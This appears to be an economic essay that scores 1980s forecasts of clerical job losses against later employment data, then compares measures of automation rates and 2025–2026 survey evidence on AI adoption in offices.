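The Bureau checks its forecasts when their target year arrives. *Evaluating the 1995 BLS Projections* (Fullerton, Andreassen and Veneri, 1997) checks the next set, which ran from 1984 to 1995. It leaves out the 1983 forecast because the Bureau had since changed how it classified jobs. The forecasts in the table that start in 1982 are therefore only roughly comparable with the final column. Each figure is best compared with the growth of all jobs in the same column.

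| Job | Leontief and Duchin, 1982–95 | Bureau's 1983 forecast, 1982–95 | Bureau's next forecast, 1984–95 | Official count, 1984–95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All clerical workers | −1% | +26% | +10% | +21% |
| Secretaries, typists and stenographers | −7% | +24% | +7% | +1% |
| Bank tellers | −18% | +29% | +5% | +10% |
| Cashiers | +39% | +47% | +30% | +53% |
| All jobs | +34% | +25% | +15% | +22% |

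Leontief and Duchin predicted a fall in total clerical jobs, but the United States gained about 4 million of them between 1984 and 1995. Hunt and Hunt's forecast was almost exactly right, since clerical jobs grew by 20.5% and all jobs by 21.8%.

The Bureau's 1983 forecast was also close. It implied that changes in staffing ratios and in the mix of industries would together eliminate about 290,000 clerical jobs by 1995. The official counts imply a loss of about 250,000 over a slightly shorter period. The Bureau's next forecast gave more weight to computerised office equipment and was less accurate, because analysts expected the equipment to slow clerical growth much more than it did.

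The model's category for secretaries had 4.95 million workers in 1982, so it must include typists and stenographers. Leontief and Duchin forecast a fall of 7%, and the Bureau's later forecast implied a rise of 7%. The number hardly changed, so the two forecasts were about equally wrong. The Bureau's 1983 forecast was much less accurate than either.

For typists alone, the pessimistic forecasts were more accurate. The Bureau expected the number of typists to grow by 3.5% from 1984 to 1995, but it fell by 28%, from 922,000 to 662,000, which was a 41% fall relative to all jobs. Leontief and Duchin's assumptions implied a 56% fall by 1990, or 35% with the law firm's 50% saving. Hunt and Hunt had reason to call Leontief and Duchin's assumption far too optimistic, but it was roughly right about the size of the fall, which came later than it implied.

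The model's forecast for typists was right partly for the wrong reason. In the model, typists disappear because each produces more pages, but in real offices managers took over much of the typing. The model projected that secretaries would lose about a fifth of their work, yet the number of secretaries fell by only 8% relative to all jobs, which suggests they had plenty to do besides typing.

Roessner's forecast is harder to check because the Bureau's review gives no total for clerks in banking and insurance. By his figures, insurance would have had 18% fewer clerks in 1995 than in 1985. Total employment in the industry grew by 27% from 1984 to 1995, so for the forecast to hold, clerks' share of insurance jobs would have had to drop by more than a third. The number of claims clerks, one of the groups at risk, grew by 55%. If bank tellers' workload grew as fast as the rest of banking, there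 would also have been about 10% fewer tellers by his figures, but there were 10% more.

### After 1995

The pessimists would have looked much better if the check had come twenty years later. Typists had nearly disappeared by 2023. Hunt and Hunt had written that the number of secretaries would "definitely increase". It rose to 3.4 million in 1995, but by 2023 it had fallen to about 1.8 million, not counting legal and medical secretaries.

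Leontief and Duchin's forecast implied that clerks' share of jobs would fall by about a quarter by 1995. The employment series covered earlier use different lists of clerical jobs, but spliced together they show a fall of that size by around 2014, roughly twenty years later than forecast.

Twenty years is a large error for anyone who had to act on the forecast. A woman who became a secretary at 20 in 1984 was 50 by 2014. A forecast of decline with no date will eventually come true for almost any occupation, so people who predicted the end of clerical work in the 1960s could also claim to have been right. Leontief and Duchin deserve credit for giving dates and publishing their assumptions, because nobody could score their forecast otherwise.

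The forecasters attributed the decline to the computers and word processors of their day, but the fall after 2000 also owed something to the internet and digital filing. The delay therefore does not prove that their reasoning was sound and merely early. If later technology caused the decline, the forecast was partly lucky.

### Why the forecasts missed

The Bureau's method was bad at predicting which jobs would shrink. Of the 348 occupations in its review, clerical and otherwise, 231 grew, and the Bureau had forecast growth for all but 16 of them. The other 117 shrank, but it had forecast a decline for only 37. A forecast of growth for every occupation would have been right about most of them while missing every decline.

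Fullerton and his co-authors tested where the errors came from by replacing parts of the forecast with the real figures. With the correct size of every industry in 1995, the Bureau would still have overestimated the number of typists by 55%. With the correct staffing ratios instead, its error would have been 8%. So nearly all of the error came from what analysts expected machines to do. They assumed the decline in typists would not speed up because a very large number of offices already had word processors, and they did not allow for a computer on almost every desk.

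The Bureau's rules made this harder to correct. It told analysts to call a change of 10–20% in a staffing ratio "significant" and one of 20% or more "very significant". After 1984 it raised these thresholds to 35% and 50%.

But the Bureau also failed to foresee new work. The number of adjustment clerks, who sort out customers' bills and complaints, grew from 130,000 to 384,000, against a forecast of 158,000. The number of bill collectors more than doubled. Together with teachers' aides, these occupations added about 770,000 jobs, nearly three times as many as typists lost. The Bureau overestimated the growth in computer operators, whose number rose 11% instead of the predicted 45% because cheaper machines took over their tasks.

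Leontief, Duchin and Roessner made the opposite mistake. They began with tasks that a machine could do and worked forward to jobs. This is a good way to see which work is at risk, but a poor guide to how long firms will take to buy the machines and reorganise, or to the jobs that will appear elsewhere. Roessner's method also made nearly every clerical job seem equally vulnerable, with each needing 39–47% of its 1980 time by 2000. But Hunt and Hunt pointed out that between 1970 and 1978 the proportion of bank staff working as telephone operators had fallen by 60%, while the proportion operating computers had more than doubled. Job counts after 1984 were also uneven, with stenographers down 39% and file clerks up 31%.

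Hunt and Hunt argued that clerical jobs would survive either because cheaper office work would create more demand for it, or because the machines would not save much labour in the first place. Clerical jobs did grow up to 1995, but that fits either explanation, so it does not prove their argument about demand. Their own evidence favoured the second explanation, at least up to the mid-1980s. Investment in finance and insurance had risen sharply since the late 1960s, yet measured productivity there had grown more slowly than in the rest of the economy. If the machines saved little labour, they would have created little extra demand. Only the first explanation gives much reason to expect clerical jobs to grow when a machine does save a great deal of labour.

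Roessner's forecast of software that writes itself was also wrong about timing. He gave a date of 1998, and automated coding came to OpenAI and Anthropic nearly thirty years later. Hunt and Hunt, whose own forecast held for about ten years, had argued that nobody could forecast occupations much further ahead than that, because over longer periods almost any technical advance becomes possible.

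## Can the past rate of automation be measured?

Forecasters in the 1980s had to guess how fast machines would take over clerks' tasks because nobody had measured how fast this had happened before. A measured past rate would also help show whether AI is a break from earlier clerical technology. The ideal measure would be the share of office tasks that machines did in each year of the past century, but no economist seems to have compiled it. The substitutes come from a chatbot's answers, experts' ratings, job advertisements and job counts, and each measures something different.

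### A chatbot's history of automation

Jones and Tonetti made the most direct attempt. The March 2026 version of their paper covers US private business since 1950 and five separate sectors. To search the literature, they used OpenAI's Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that finds sources and writes reports on them, instead of hiring research assistants. They first had it list 100 to 150 tasks for each sector that people could do in principle and that the sector needed both in 1950 and today. For car-making, these include assembling engines and attaching tyres. They then asked it what percentage of each task machines did, at roughly ten-year intervals. The share of tasks automated (β) is the average of these percentages, with every task counted equally.

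For private business, the chatbot's answers put β at 33% in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The automation rate (x) is the yearly rise in β divided by 1 − β, the share of tasks that people still do. That share fell from 67% to 19% over 73 years. If it shrank by the same percentage each year, the rate was:

x = ln(0.67 / 0.19) / 73 = 1.26 / 73 ≈ 1.7% a year

At that pace, machines need about 40 years to take over half of the tasks that people still do.

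The same calculation gives 1.6% a year for 1950–75, 1.9% for 1975–2000 and 1.7% since then. By this measure, the mainframe, the personal computer and the internet hardly changed the pace of automation. That may be true, but the method could also produce a steady rate even if the true rate varied. If Deep Research finds little evidence about a task in one decade, it can fill the gap with a number between those for the decades before and after.

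The table shows the rates for each sector. The last two columns show how much faster, at a minimum, machines improved at their tasks than workers did at theirs, in percentage points a year.

| Sector | Years | Automation rate (% a year) | Machines' lead over workers | Lead if the rate were half as high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950–2023 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.1 |
| Agriculture | 1950–2021 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.7 |
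| Retail trade | 1987–2017 | 1.6 | 8.5 | 2.2 |
| Motor vehicles | 1987–2017 | 2.4 | 5.5 | 1.4 |
| Software | 1987–2017 | 3.2 | 3.8 | −1.0 |
| Computers | 1987–2017 | 4.2 | 9.5 | 2.0 |

Of the last two sectors, "computers" means the factories that make computers and other electronics, and "software" means the whole publishing industry, including software firms. Neither rate measures how fast computers took over work in the offices that bought them. The private business rate, the starting point for Jones and Tonetti's "continuation" scenario for AI, includes office work but combines it with other work, such as farming and trucking.

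### If the rate is wrong

Jones and Tonetti needed the automation rate to work out how much of past productivity growth came from automation. They measured productivity as output per unit of labour and machinery combined. In private business, it grew by 1.2% a year.

Their calculation begins with output per worker, adjusted for labour's share of income, which grew by 2.3% a year. It divides that growth into two parts. The first comes from people getting better at their tasks and from general improvements. The second comes from automation, which lets workers concentrate on fewer tasks, and equals x / (1 − σ), where σ is the elasticity of substitution. With x at 1.7% and σ at 0.3, the second part is 2.4%, slightly more than the total, so the first is about −0.1%.

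Productivity still grew by 1.2% a year, so machines must have improved a great deal at the tasks they already did. Owners of machines and other capital receive about 35% of income, and the model weights the machines' lead by that share. The lead is therefore at least (1.2 + 0.1) / 0.35, or 3.6 points a year when calculated from unrounded figures.

If machines took over tasks at only half the measured rate, the concentration effect would be 1.2%. People's improvement and general progress would then have to supply the other 1.1%, almost matching the 1.2% growth in productivity, and the machines' lead would shrink to 0.1 points. Because that lead is a minimum, machines could still have improved much faster than workers, but the data would no longer show it.

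An error of that size is plausible. The rate would be half as high if machines did 64% of tasks in 2023 instead of 81%. Few people could say with confidence which figure is closer to the truth, and the answer depends partly on how finely the list divides the work that people still do. The chatbot's published instructions for the car industry also refer to the fraction of "farms" that had automated each task, evidently a leftover from the instructions for agriculture.

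In their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called the chatbot's estimate the key "weak link" in their results. In March they still planned to repeat the queries many times to find the margin of error. Their slides from a January 2026 talk, *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti 2026), also list Google's Gemini as a check. But two chatbots trained on much the same texts could easily make the same mistakes.

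The estimated lead also depends on σ. The slides use σ = 0.5, which gives a lead of 6.2 points for private business from the same automation rate. At σ = 0.1 the lead is 2.2 points. By July 2026 Jones and Tonetti were using 0.2, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blogger's critique of their paper.

The same two uncertain numbers affect their most striking historical result, an estimate of how much productivity growth would have been lost if machines had kept improving but had taken over no new tasks after 1950. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth, because the tasks left to people would have held back the rest. The slides put the loss at 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen, but at only 45% if the automation rate was half as high. Automation was important in all of these versions, but its estimated contribution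 ranges from just under half of productivity growth to more than all of it.

Economists can also infer automation from industry statistics without asking a chatbot. Jones and Tonetti describe a 2024 study of manufacturing in which Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu assumed that productivity grows only because machines take over more tasks or get better at the ones they already do. They found that machines' productivity at each task had hardly grown since 1960, which conflicts with Jones and Tonetti's finding that machines improved quickly. *Automation, Growth and Factor Shares* (Martinez, 2019) builds another measure of the tasks that American workers perform, to help explain changes in labour's share of industries' income. These methods avoid a chatbot's errors, but their results depend on what the economist assumes about how productivity grows.

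### Experts' ratings of 832 jobs

*Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis* (Scholl and Hanson, 2019) uses 1,505 ratings of how automated 832 jobs were between 1999 and 2019. The ratings come from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations. Scholl and Hanson reasoned that if a new kind of automation had arrived, the average rating should have risen, or different kinds of jobs should have become automated.

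Pay, employment and two published scores of how vulnerable jobs were to automation together explained about 15% of the differences in how automated jobs were rated. The 25 most useful job features in O*NET explained about 55%. The strongest predictor was whether equipment sets the pace of the work, and another was how much the job involves repeating the same tasks. The features that best predicted automation in 1999 were still the best predictors in 2019. Jobs that became more automated did not, on average, lose pay or employment.

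Hanson, an economist who writes the blog Overcoming Bias, conceded that the average could be misleading. In his post *Automation*, he quotes the paper's warning that experts' standards may have drifted, so automation could have risen greatly without changing the ratings. An expert in 1999 might have called an office with email and a shared database highly automated, and one in 2019 might have called it ordinary. The finding about which jobs get automated is more reliable, because it would hold even if standards had drifted by the same amount for every job.

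The one change the researchers found was that jobs had become more like those that machines take over, by enough to predict a rise in automation of about a third of a standard deviation. Overcoming Bias' *No Recent Automation Revolution* suggests that this happened because machines had taken over neighbouring tasks. If so, automating some tasks makes it easier to automate others, much as AT&T's billing and numbering had to change before callers could dial.

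The 2019 result is now mainly evidence about the period before generative AI. In May 2025 Hanson added a note that, according to Scholl, five more years of data had changed the results little. But this is limited evidence about the effects of generative AI, because O*NET is updated slowly. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) explain that each annual release has new information on about 100 occupations and repeats old ratings for the other 800, so a full update takes about nine years. If the extra data ran to 2024, only about 200 occupations would have had new ratings since ChatGPT's release, and some of the experts who supplied them would have been describing offices that had barely tried it.

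Scott Sampson, of Brigham Young University's business school, used old and new O*NET data to test two models that predict which jobs machines will take over. He was surprised to find that highly automated jobs tended to gain less automation afterwards. A constant automation rate would produce that pattern. If machines took over 1.7% of a job's remaining tasks each year, a job that was 80% automated would gain about 0.3 percentage points in a year, while one that was 20% automated would gain about 1.4. Careless ratings would also produce it, because a job that one expert rates too high is likely to get a lower rating from the next.

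### What job counts can show

An alternative to subjective ratings is to count the people in each job. In 2022 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) reviewed 27 occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples of jobs at risk from AI and robots. It found little support for a general acceleration of job losses or a break with earlier trends.

The Bureau divided the 27 into two groups. Ten occupations, such as interpreters, cleaners and truck drivers, had probably lost little work to earlier computers. Employment in them grew by 13.9% between 2008 and 2018, about twice as fast as in all jobs. The number of interpreters and translators rose by 49% even though machine translation improved greatly. Employment in the other 17, which older computers had already affected, grew by only 2.7%. They include customer service representatives, whose number rose by 32%, and reservation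 agents, whose number fell by 21%. But the number of reservation agents had fallen by 36% in the decade to 2009, when travel websites were new.

The review also shows that it is unusual for an occupation to collapse. Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of US jobs were at risk of automation within about 20 years. To lose 47% of its jobs in 20 years, an occupation has to shrink by about a quarter each decade. Only 15% of occupations, which held 9% of jobs, shrank that fast between 1999 and 2018. About half of all workers were in occupations that grew or shrank by no more than 10% a decade.

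Even the steepest falls in employment may have had little to do with automation. The number of telemarketers halved between 2008 and 2018, which the Bureau attributes mostly to "do not call" lists and caller ID. The number of computer programmers fell by 41%, which it attributes mostly to offshoring. An occupation can also grow while machines take over many of its tasks, as bank tellers and claims clerks did after 1984. The review's data stop in 2019, and only three of its 27 occupations belong to the official group for office work, including people who stock shelves. The review is therefore good evidence against the alarm of the 2010s, but it provides little evidence about clerks and none about generative AI.

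Deming, Ong and Summers studied the whole job market since 1880 instead of selected occupations. Their measure of occupational churn adds up the changes in each occupation's share of employment over a period, counting rises and falls alike. If clerks fell from 13% of workers to 10% and managers rose from 10% to 13%, the two changes would add 6 points of churn. The economists found less churn between 1990 and 2017, when computers reached almost every desk, than in any earlier period they measured. The earlier periods had more churn largely because of the great shift from farms to factories and offices.

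Churn therefore gives little reason to think that computers transformed the labour market unusually fast. But it doesn't directly measure changes in tasks, and the average can hide a group that is changing quickly. The same economists' figures, converted to yearly rates, show office and administrative support's share of jobs shrinking by about 1.3% a year in the decade to 2012 and 2.5% a year in the next. These rates are the closest thing to a recent baseline for clerks.

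### Cognitive tasks

Job counts miss changes within a job. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) analysed 7.8 million job advertisements from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Boston Globe*, counting words that described different kinds of task. It found that about 88% of the change in tasks between 1950 and 2000 took place within job titles. The other 12% came from some job titles growing and others shrinking, which is the kind of change a census can detect.

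Their study is also the only long series here that separates cognitive tasks from physical ones. Mentions of routine cognitive tasks, which cover much of what clerks did, fell from 2.0 to 0.9 per 1,000 words. Mentions of non-routine analytic tasks rose from 2.9 to 5.5, and mentions of non-routine tasks that involve dealing with people rose from 5.0 to 7.1.

The fall in routine cognitive tasks is 1.6% a year, almost the same as the chatbot's rate for private business. This similarity is not confirmation, because tasks can disappear from job advertisements for reasons other than automation. Employers advertise the parts of a job that they think will attract or screen applicants, so they may stop mentioning filing long before workers stop doing it. A routine task can also disappear from advertisements because the work moved abroad or because, like typing, it became something everyone does. The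 method for matching words to occupations is also imprecise. When the researchers tested it on modern online advertisements, it chose the right detailed occupation out of 840 possibilities 36% of the time. Still, their evidence that routine office tasks declined steadily for fifty years is stronger than any count of typists.

Other measures come close to isolating office work but can't supply a rate. Jones and Tonetti's January slides charted automation in finance, the most clerical of the industries they looked at, but their March version omits it. In *The Labor Market Incidence of New Technologies* (2025), GPT-4o judged whether a computer without AI could do each O*NET task without human help, and whether a system such as a large language model could. This separates what is new about AI from what older software could already do. But it measures what machines could do rather than what firms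 have automated, and it covers one moment rather than a century.

The finance study *From Clerks to Agentic-AI* compares eras by counting words in companies' annual reports. For the computer era it counts words such as "terminals" and "spreadsheets", and for the AI era it counts "machine learning" and "generative AI", giving direct references to AI more weight than general ones to automation. Because the word lists differ, a higher score in one era does not mean that machines took over more work in it. The scores are better for comparing firms in the same period, when the word list is the same, but even then companies may mention AI to please investors.

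### Tasks that did not exist in 1950

A list of tasks that businesses needed in both 1950 and 2023 leaves out tasks that people started doing after 1950, such as repairing computers or managing a website, and old tasks that have vanished, such as punching cards for a tabulator. Jones and Tonetti keep the list fixed partly because, in a model where every task is essential, an extra task adds a weak link and could reduce output.

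The measured rate depends on whether the task list includes new tasks, because people often do new tasks first. Suppose machines now do 81 of 100 old tasks and 10 of 30 new ones. They then do 91 of 130 tasks, or 70%, and by the same formula the rate since 1950 falls from 1.7% to 1.1% a year. The lower figure is the net result of automation and reinstatement, which is what matters to a displaced clerk looking for work, while the higher figure is closer to what an engineer would want to know about machines.

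*Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting and inventory clerks using a series that takes into account new tasks and the expertise a job requires. According to Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs*, Autor tracked the tasks that entered and left job descriptions between 1977 and 2018. Proofreaders lost the simple task of checking spelling and gained the more expert work of helping people write. Like the accounting clerks, they became better paid but fewer in number.

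Tracking both kinds of change clearly improves on a fixed list, but job descriptions do not show where a lost task went. Software took over the proofreader's spell-checking, but much of the secretary's typing went to her manager. A researcher who counted every lost task as automated would therefore overstate the rate of automation.

### Would a break show up?

The table compares the series on the points that matter for AI.

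| Series | Latest data | Separates cognitive tasks? | Counts new tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 2023; 2017 for most sectors | No | No |
| Scholl and Hanson | 2019, with a later update | No | Yes, if raters consider them |
| BLS review | 2019 | No | Only through job numbers |
| Occupational churn | 2022 for office work | No | Only through job numbers |
| Atalay and colleagues | 2000 | Yes | Yes, if employers advertise them |
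| Autor and Thompson | 2018 | No, it grades expertise | Yes |

The Bayesian Investor blog argues that the data end too soon to show what AI is doing. It says AI crossed a threshold about ten years ago, when systems began to apply what they had learned in one task to others, but has not yet spread far enough to affect the figures. It predicts that by about 2030 machines will outdo people even at the jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect to resist automation for decades, such as rewiring an old building. Old data can neither support nor refute this view.

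More recent data would be of limited help, because the measure is too coarse. Suppose the rate in private business jumped from 1.7% a year to 4.2%, the computer industry's rate, at the end of 2023. By 2028 machines would do 84.6% of the tasks, compared with 82.5% at the old rate, a difference of about two tasks in 100. Even after ten years the gap would be only about 3.5 points. A much bigger jump, to 15% a year, would be easier to see, because machines would do 91% of the tasks by 2028.

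Errors in the chatbot's answers could easily account for a difference of two points. If the true share in 2023 was 86% rather than 81%, the rate since 2000 was 3.0% a year, and if it was 76%, the rate was 0.7%. Private business could therefore have been automating almost as fast as the software industry, or hardly at all. The same error has less effect on the long-run average, moving the rate since 1950 only to between 1.4% and 2.1%. Jones and Tonetti's figures are thus more useful as a rough historical baseline than for detecting a change in the past few years, although they would be unreliable for either purpose if the chatbot was wrong about the whole list.

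The cost of computing is much easier to measure than the rate of automation. In a 2007 study, the economist William Nordhaus estimated that computing performance had improved at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did sums by hand, and he found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. Jones and Tonetti note that a chip now has 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, an increase of roughly 40% a year. Yet the automation rate they estimate for private business over the same period stayed below 2% a year.

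A sudden improvement in machines does not have to cause a sudden change in how much work they do. The cost of arithmetic collapsed, but clerks still had to collect the figures and decide what to do with them. Similarly, falling AI prices or rising test scores would be evidence of a break in the technology, but someone would still have to measure which tasks machines do to know whether automation had changed as suddenly.

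For a single task, counting equipment works better than asking experts or chatbots. Counting dial telephones gave a rate for local switching without anyone having to judge how automated an exchange was. An insurer could likewise count the claims it settles without a person, and a bank could count the customer calls that software answers from start to finish. But the rate for one task doesn't show how quickly a whole office is automating. AT&T's switching rate was almost zero for decades and then rose quickly, and an average over many tasks can stay steady even though each task changes quickly when its turn comes.

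## How AI adoption and its effects on jobs compare with earlier office machines

Economists have no measure of AI's share of office work comparable to the count of dial telephones in the Bell System. Most of what they know about AI's spread comes from surveys asking firms and workers whether they use it, and the share saying yes ranges from a quarter to more than three-quarters.

### How many firms and workers use AI

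The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every two weeks and has asked about AI since September 2023. At that time, 3.7% of firms had used AI in the previous two weeks (Tabarrok, *AI and Employment*, 2026). The figure was 25.0% for the two weeks to 1 November 2026 (table in Kent Applied, *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, 2026).

Those two figures measure different things. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked whether a firm had used AI "in producing goods or services". A factory whose sales office drafted letters with a chatbot could truthfully answer no. The Bureau then began asking about use "in any of its business functions", and the share of firms answering yes rose at once from about 10% to 17%.

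*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, reports the jump by industry. The share of firms reporting AI use rose from roughly 23% to 33% in professional services, but more than doubled in manufacturing, from 5% to 12%. No single correction can therefore join the two halves of the series. The uneven jump also suggests that the old question mostly missed office work, since a manufacturer is more likely to use a chatbot in its offices than on its production line.

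In October 2026 the Bureau changed the question again because of an executive order, this time to ask about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder of the old name (Willison 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The last reading under the old wording was 24.6%, and the next two were 24.2% and 25.0%, so the new name seems to have made little difference.

Only the readings between the two changes are strictly comparable, and they rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart that appeared to show large companies giving up on AI. But under the broader question, use at firms with at least 250 employees rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. A few months of readings, whether rising or falling, are weak evidence of how widely a technology will eventually be used.

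Other surveys give much higher figures, and Allen attributes most of the difference to what each one counts. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, so tiny firms make up most of any count of firms. The 0.9% of firms with 250 or more employees use AI most and employ 56% of workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed Census Bureau survey answers from about 117,000 businesses and found that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

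The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asks executives instead, and weights their answers by employment. If a bank's fraud department uses AI, every teller at the bank counts as working for a firm that uses it. The payments company Ramp counts businesses that pay for an AI product, but only those in its own transaction data, as Benaich (2026) points out in *AI adoption in 2026*. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) presents Ramp's figure as covering all businesses.

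Two surveys collect data on AI use directly from workers. The Real-Time Population Survey covers about 5,000 working-age adults online each quarter, and its results appear in Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*. The U.S. Census Bureau also runs a household survey, described in its *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026).

| What the figure counts | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
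| Firms that used AI in the past two weeks (Census Bureau) | 25.0% | November 2026 |
| Firms that paid for an AI product that month (Ramp) | 55.9% | September 2026 |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to its executives (Atlanta Fed) | 78% | November 2025 |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job (Real-Time Population Survey) | 40.5% | August 2026 |
| Workers who have used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks (Census Bureau) | 55% | March 2026 |

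The figures in the last two rows are closer than they look. In the Census Bureau's household survey, 30% of the people who had ever used AI at work had not used it in the previous week, so only about 39% of all workers had used it at work that week.

The Real-Time Population Survey found that 41% of workers used generative AI on the job in November 2025, but a Federal Reserve household survey found only one in four doing so a month earlier, as The Washington Times (2026) reported. The Real-Time Population Survey draws its respondents from a paid online panel, which might attract keen users of technology. The survey's economists answer that their ChatGPT figures match those of a survey that recruits by postal address and includes people without internet access.

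The survey's recent trend is also odd. Nordqvist (2026), in *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI*, reported its May 2026 figure as 45.2%, so use at work fell by nearly five points in three months. With about 3,500 workers in each round, chance alone would rarely produce such a large drop. Yet Edelman (2026), in *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled*, found that the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. The share of working hours spent using AI also fell between May and August, from 6.3% to 5.3%, which does not fit the possible explanation that occasional users stopped using AI while regular users came to rely on it more.

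### The personal computer at the same age

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2026), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, compared AI's spread with that of the personal computer and the internet. They modelled their questions on those in government surveys about computers between 1984 and 2003, and measured each technology's adoption from its first mass-market product. By late 2024, 27% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week. They conclude that workers adopted it faster than the PC, and that its lead over both the PC and the internet was even wider among adults in general.

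The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that about 20% of adults used a PC three years after its mass introduction, while 39.4% used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release. In the tracker's more recent comparison, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time that PCs took. Generative AI reached that level about three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, so PCs must have taken more than ten years.

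How much faster AI has spread at work is less certain than these figures suggest. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, where Bick is an adviser, also wrote in *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* that firms and workers were taking up generative AI "as rapidly as" PCs in the 1980s, not more rapidly. AI was also easier to try. An office in 1984 had to buy a PC, find space for it and teach somebody to use it, while a clerk in 2023 could open a chatbot on the computer already on her desk. Some of AI's speed is therefore due to the computers already in place, and a fairer comparison might be with new programs for existing computers.

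Quick uptake of AI does little to settle whether it is continuous with earlier clerical technology. Narayanan and Kapoor expect many people to try AI quickly and firms to reorganise slowly, while Amodei expects both to happen quickly. The dial telephone shows how long the gap between early use and reorganisation can be, since AT&T had workable equipment by 1917 but did not finish installing it everywhere until 1978. The two views differ on how soon firms will hand over whole tasks to AI, which the share of workers who use it does not measure.

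### Whether use means automation

A lawyer who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph and a company that lets software answer all its customers' emails both count as users of AI, but only the company has automated a task. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) come closest to separating these two kinds of use in *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, by asking workers about tasks instead of jobs.

Economists used four rounds of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025 to May 2026. Each worker entered a job title and saw the ten most important tasks for that job in O*NET. Workers ticked the tasks they did, and AI users then ticked those they regularly used it for. The economists call the result "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI, but the highest rate for any single task was 61%, for reading documents to gather technical information.

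The study also sets out how such rates translate into output:

gain in output = sum over all tasks of (ω × a × g)

Here ω is a task's share of all work, a is the share of people doing the task who use AI for it, and g is how much more productive AI makes them at it. Suppose writing emails is 10% of an office's work, 40% of staff use AI for it, and AI makes them 25% more productive at it. Output then rises by 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.25, or 1%.

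In that formula, the adoption rate a can rise without a machine taking over a task, and it mostly measures augmentation. If every clerk used AI to draft emails but still read, corrected and sent each one, a would be 100%, while the share of tasks automated would depend on whether drafting counted as a separate task. Estimates for the typewriter and the word processor also depend on how a job is divided into tasks.

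Time saved is a somewhat better guide. Users of generative AI reported savings equal to 1.4% of all US work hours in late 2024 and 2.1% in August 2026. If every hour saved counted as automated work, the automation rate since ChatGPT's release would be about 0.6% a year. That is roughly a third of the 1.7% a year that Jones and Tonetti estimated for private business since 1950.

That does not mean automation has slowed, because their rate covers every kind of machine, and AI's contribution comes on top of whatever older machines are still taking over. People are also poor judges of their own savings. The estimate leaves out work that AI does without a person, such as answering calls through an automated phone system, because the survey covers only workers who know they are using AI. Still, nothing here yet looks like a jump to 15% a year, which would stand out in the historical record.

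Firms' reports agree with the workers'. Tabarrok summarises the answers to supplementary questions that the Census Bureau asked firms between November 2025 and February 2026. Among firms using AI, 44% reported that it had helped with work an employee already did, 10% that it had performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% that it had introduced a task nobody had been doing. In this small sample of effects, new tasks are about as common as replaced ones, as we would expect from the history of reinstatement. But the questions did not cover whether people or software now do the new tasks.

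AI is taking over more of employees' tasks, but from a very small base. Of the firms where AI had taken over tasks, 7.1% reported that it had taken over a large number, up from 2.4% two years earlier. Bonney and colleagues found that 71% reported only a small number. Since 18% of US firms used AI, 10% of those had replaced tasks with it and 7.1% of those had replaced many, AI had taken over a large number of tasks at about one US firm in 800.

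The Bureau also asked firms what they had changed to make use of AI, and 64% had changed nothing, while 15% had built new ways of working. As Narayanan would expect, most firms were using the new technology without reorganizing their work around it. This is good evidence for continuity so far, though most of these firms had used AI for less than three years.

### How well AI does office work, and who uses it for that

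AI's test scores on office work have risen much faster than these rates of use. In 2025 the best systems matched or beat up to 47% of professionals on GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites this result as a sign of how quickly AI was improving. By the spring of 2026 GPT-5.4 had reached 83% on GDPval, but the best system still scored only about 4% on the Remote Labor Index, which tests longer freelance projects. Both scores are probably higher now, since newer models have come out.

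AI already differs from earlier office machines in the kinds of tasks it can attempt. GDPval tests a single system on work from dozens of professions, which no earlier office machine could have attempted. Whether AI can finish a whole piece of work matters more for jobs, and the two tests give conflicting results on that.

Clerks do much of the work that should be easiest for AI, yet many hardly use it. Economists score each occupation for "exposure", meaning how much of its work AI could speed up. Bick and his co-authors compared the adoption rate they expected from these scores with the rate they found.

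| Job | Workers using AI (%) | Rate predicted from exposure (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 7.6 | 54.0 |
| Medical secretaries and administrative assistants | 16.8 | 61.0 |
| Bank tellers | 18.1 | 51.8 |
| Data entry keyers | 26.7 | 56.1 |
| Customer service representatives | 30.1 | 61.0 |
| Insurance claims and policy clerks | 34.4 | 61.0 |
| Chief executives | 79.7 | 52.4 |

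Six of the ten occupations that fell furthest short of their predicted rate were clerical. The figure for any one job is rough, because the study includes occupations with as few as 20 respondents, and its figure of 61% for construction equipment operators is hard to believe. But chance is a less likely explanation when six clerical jobs all fall short.

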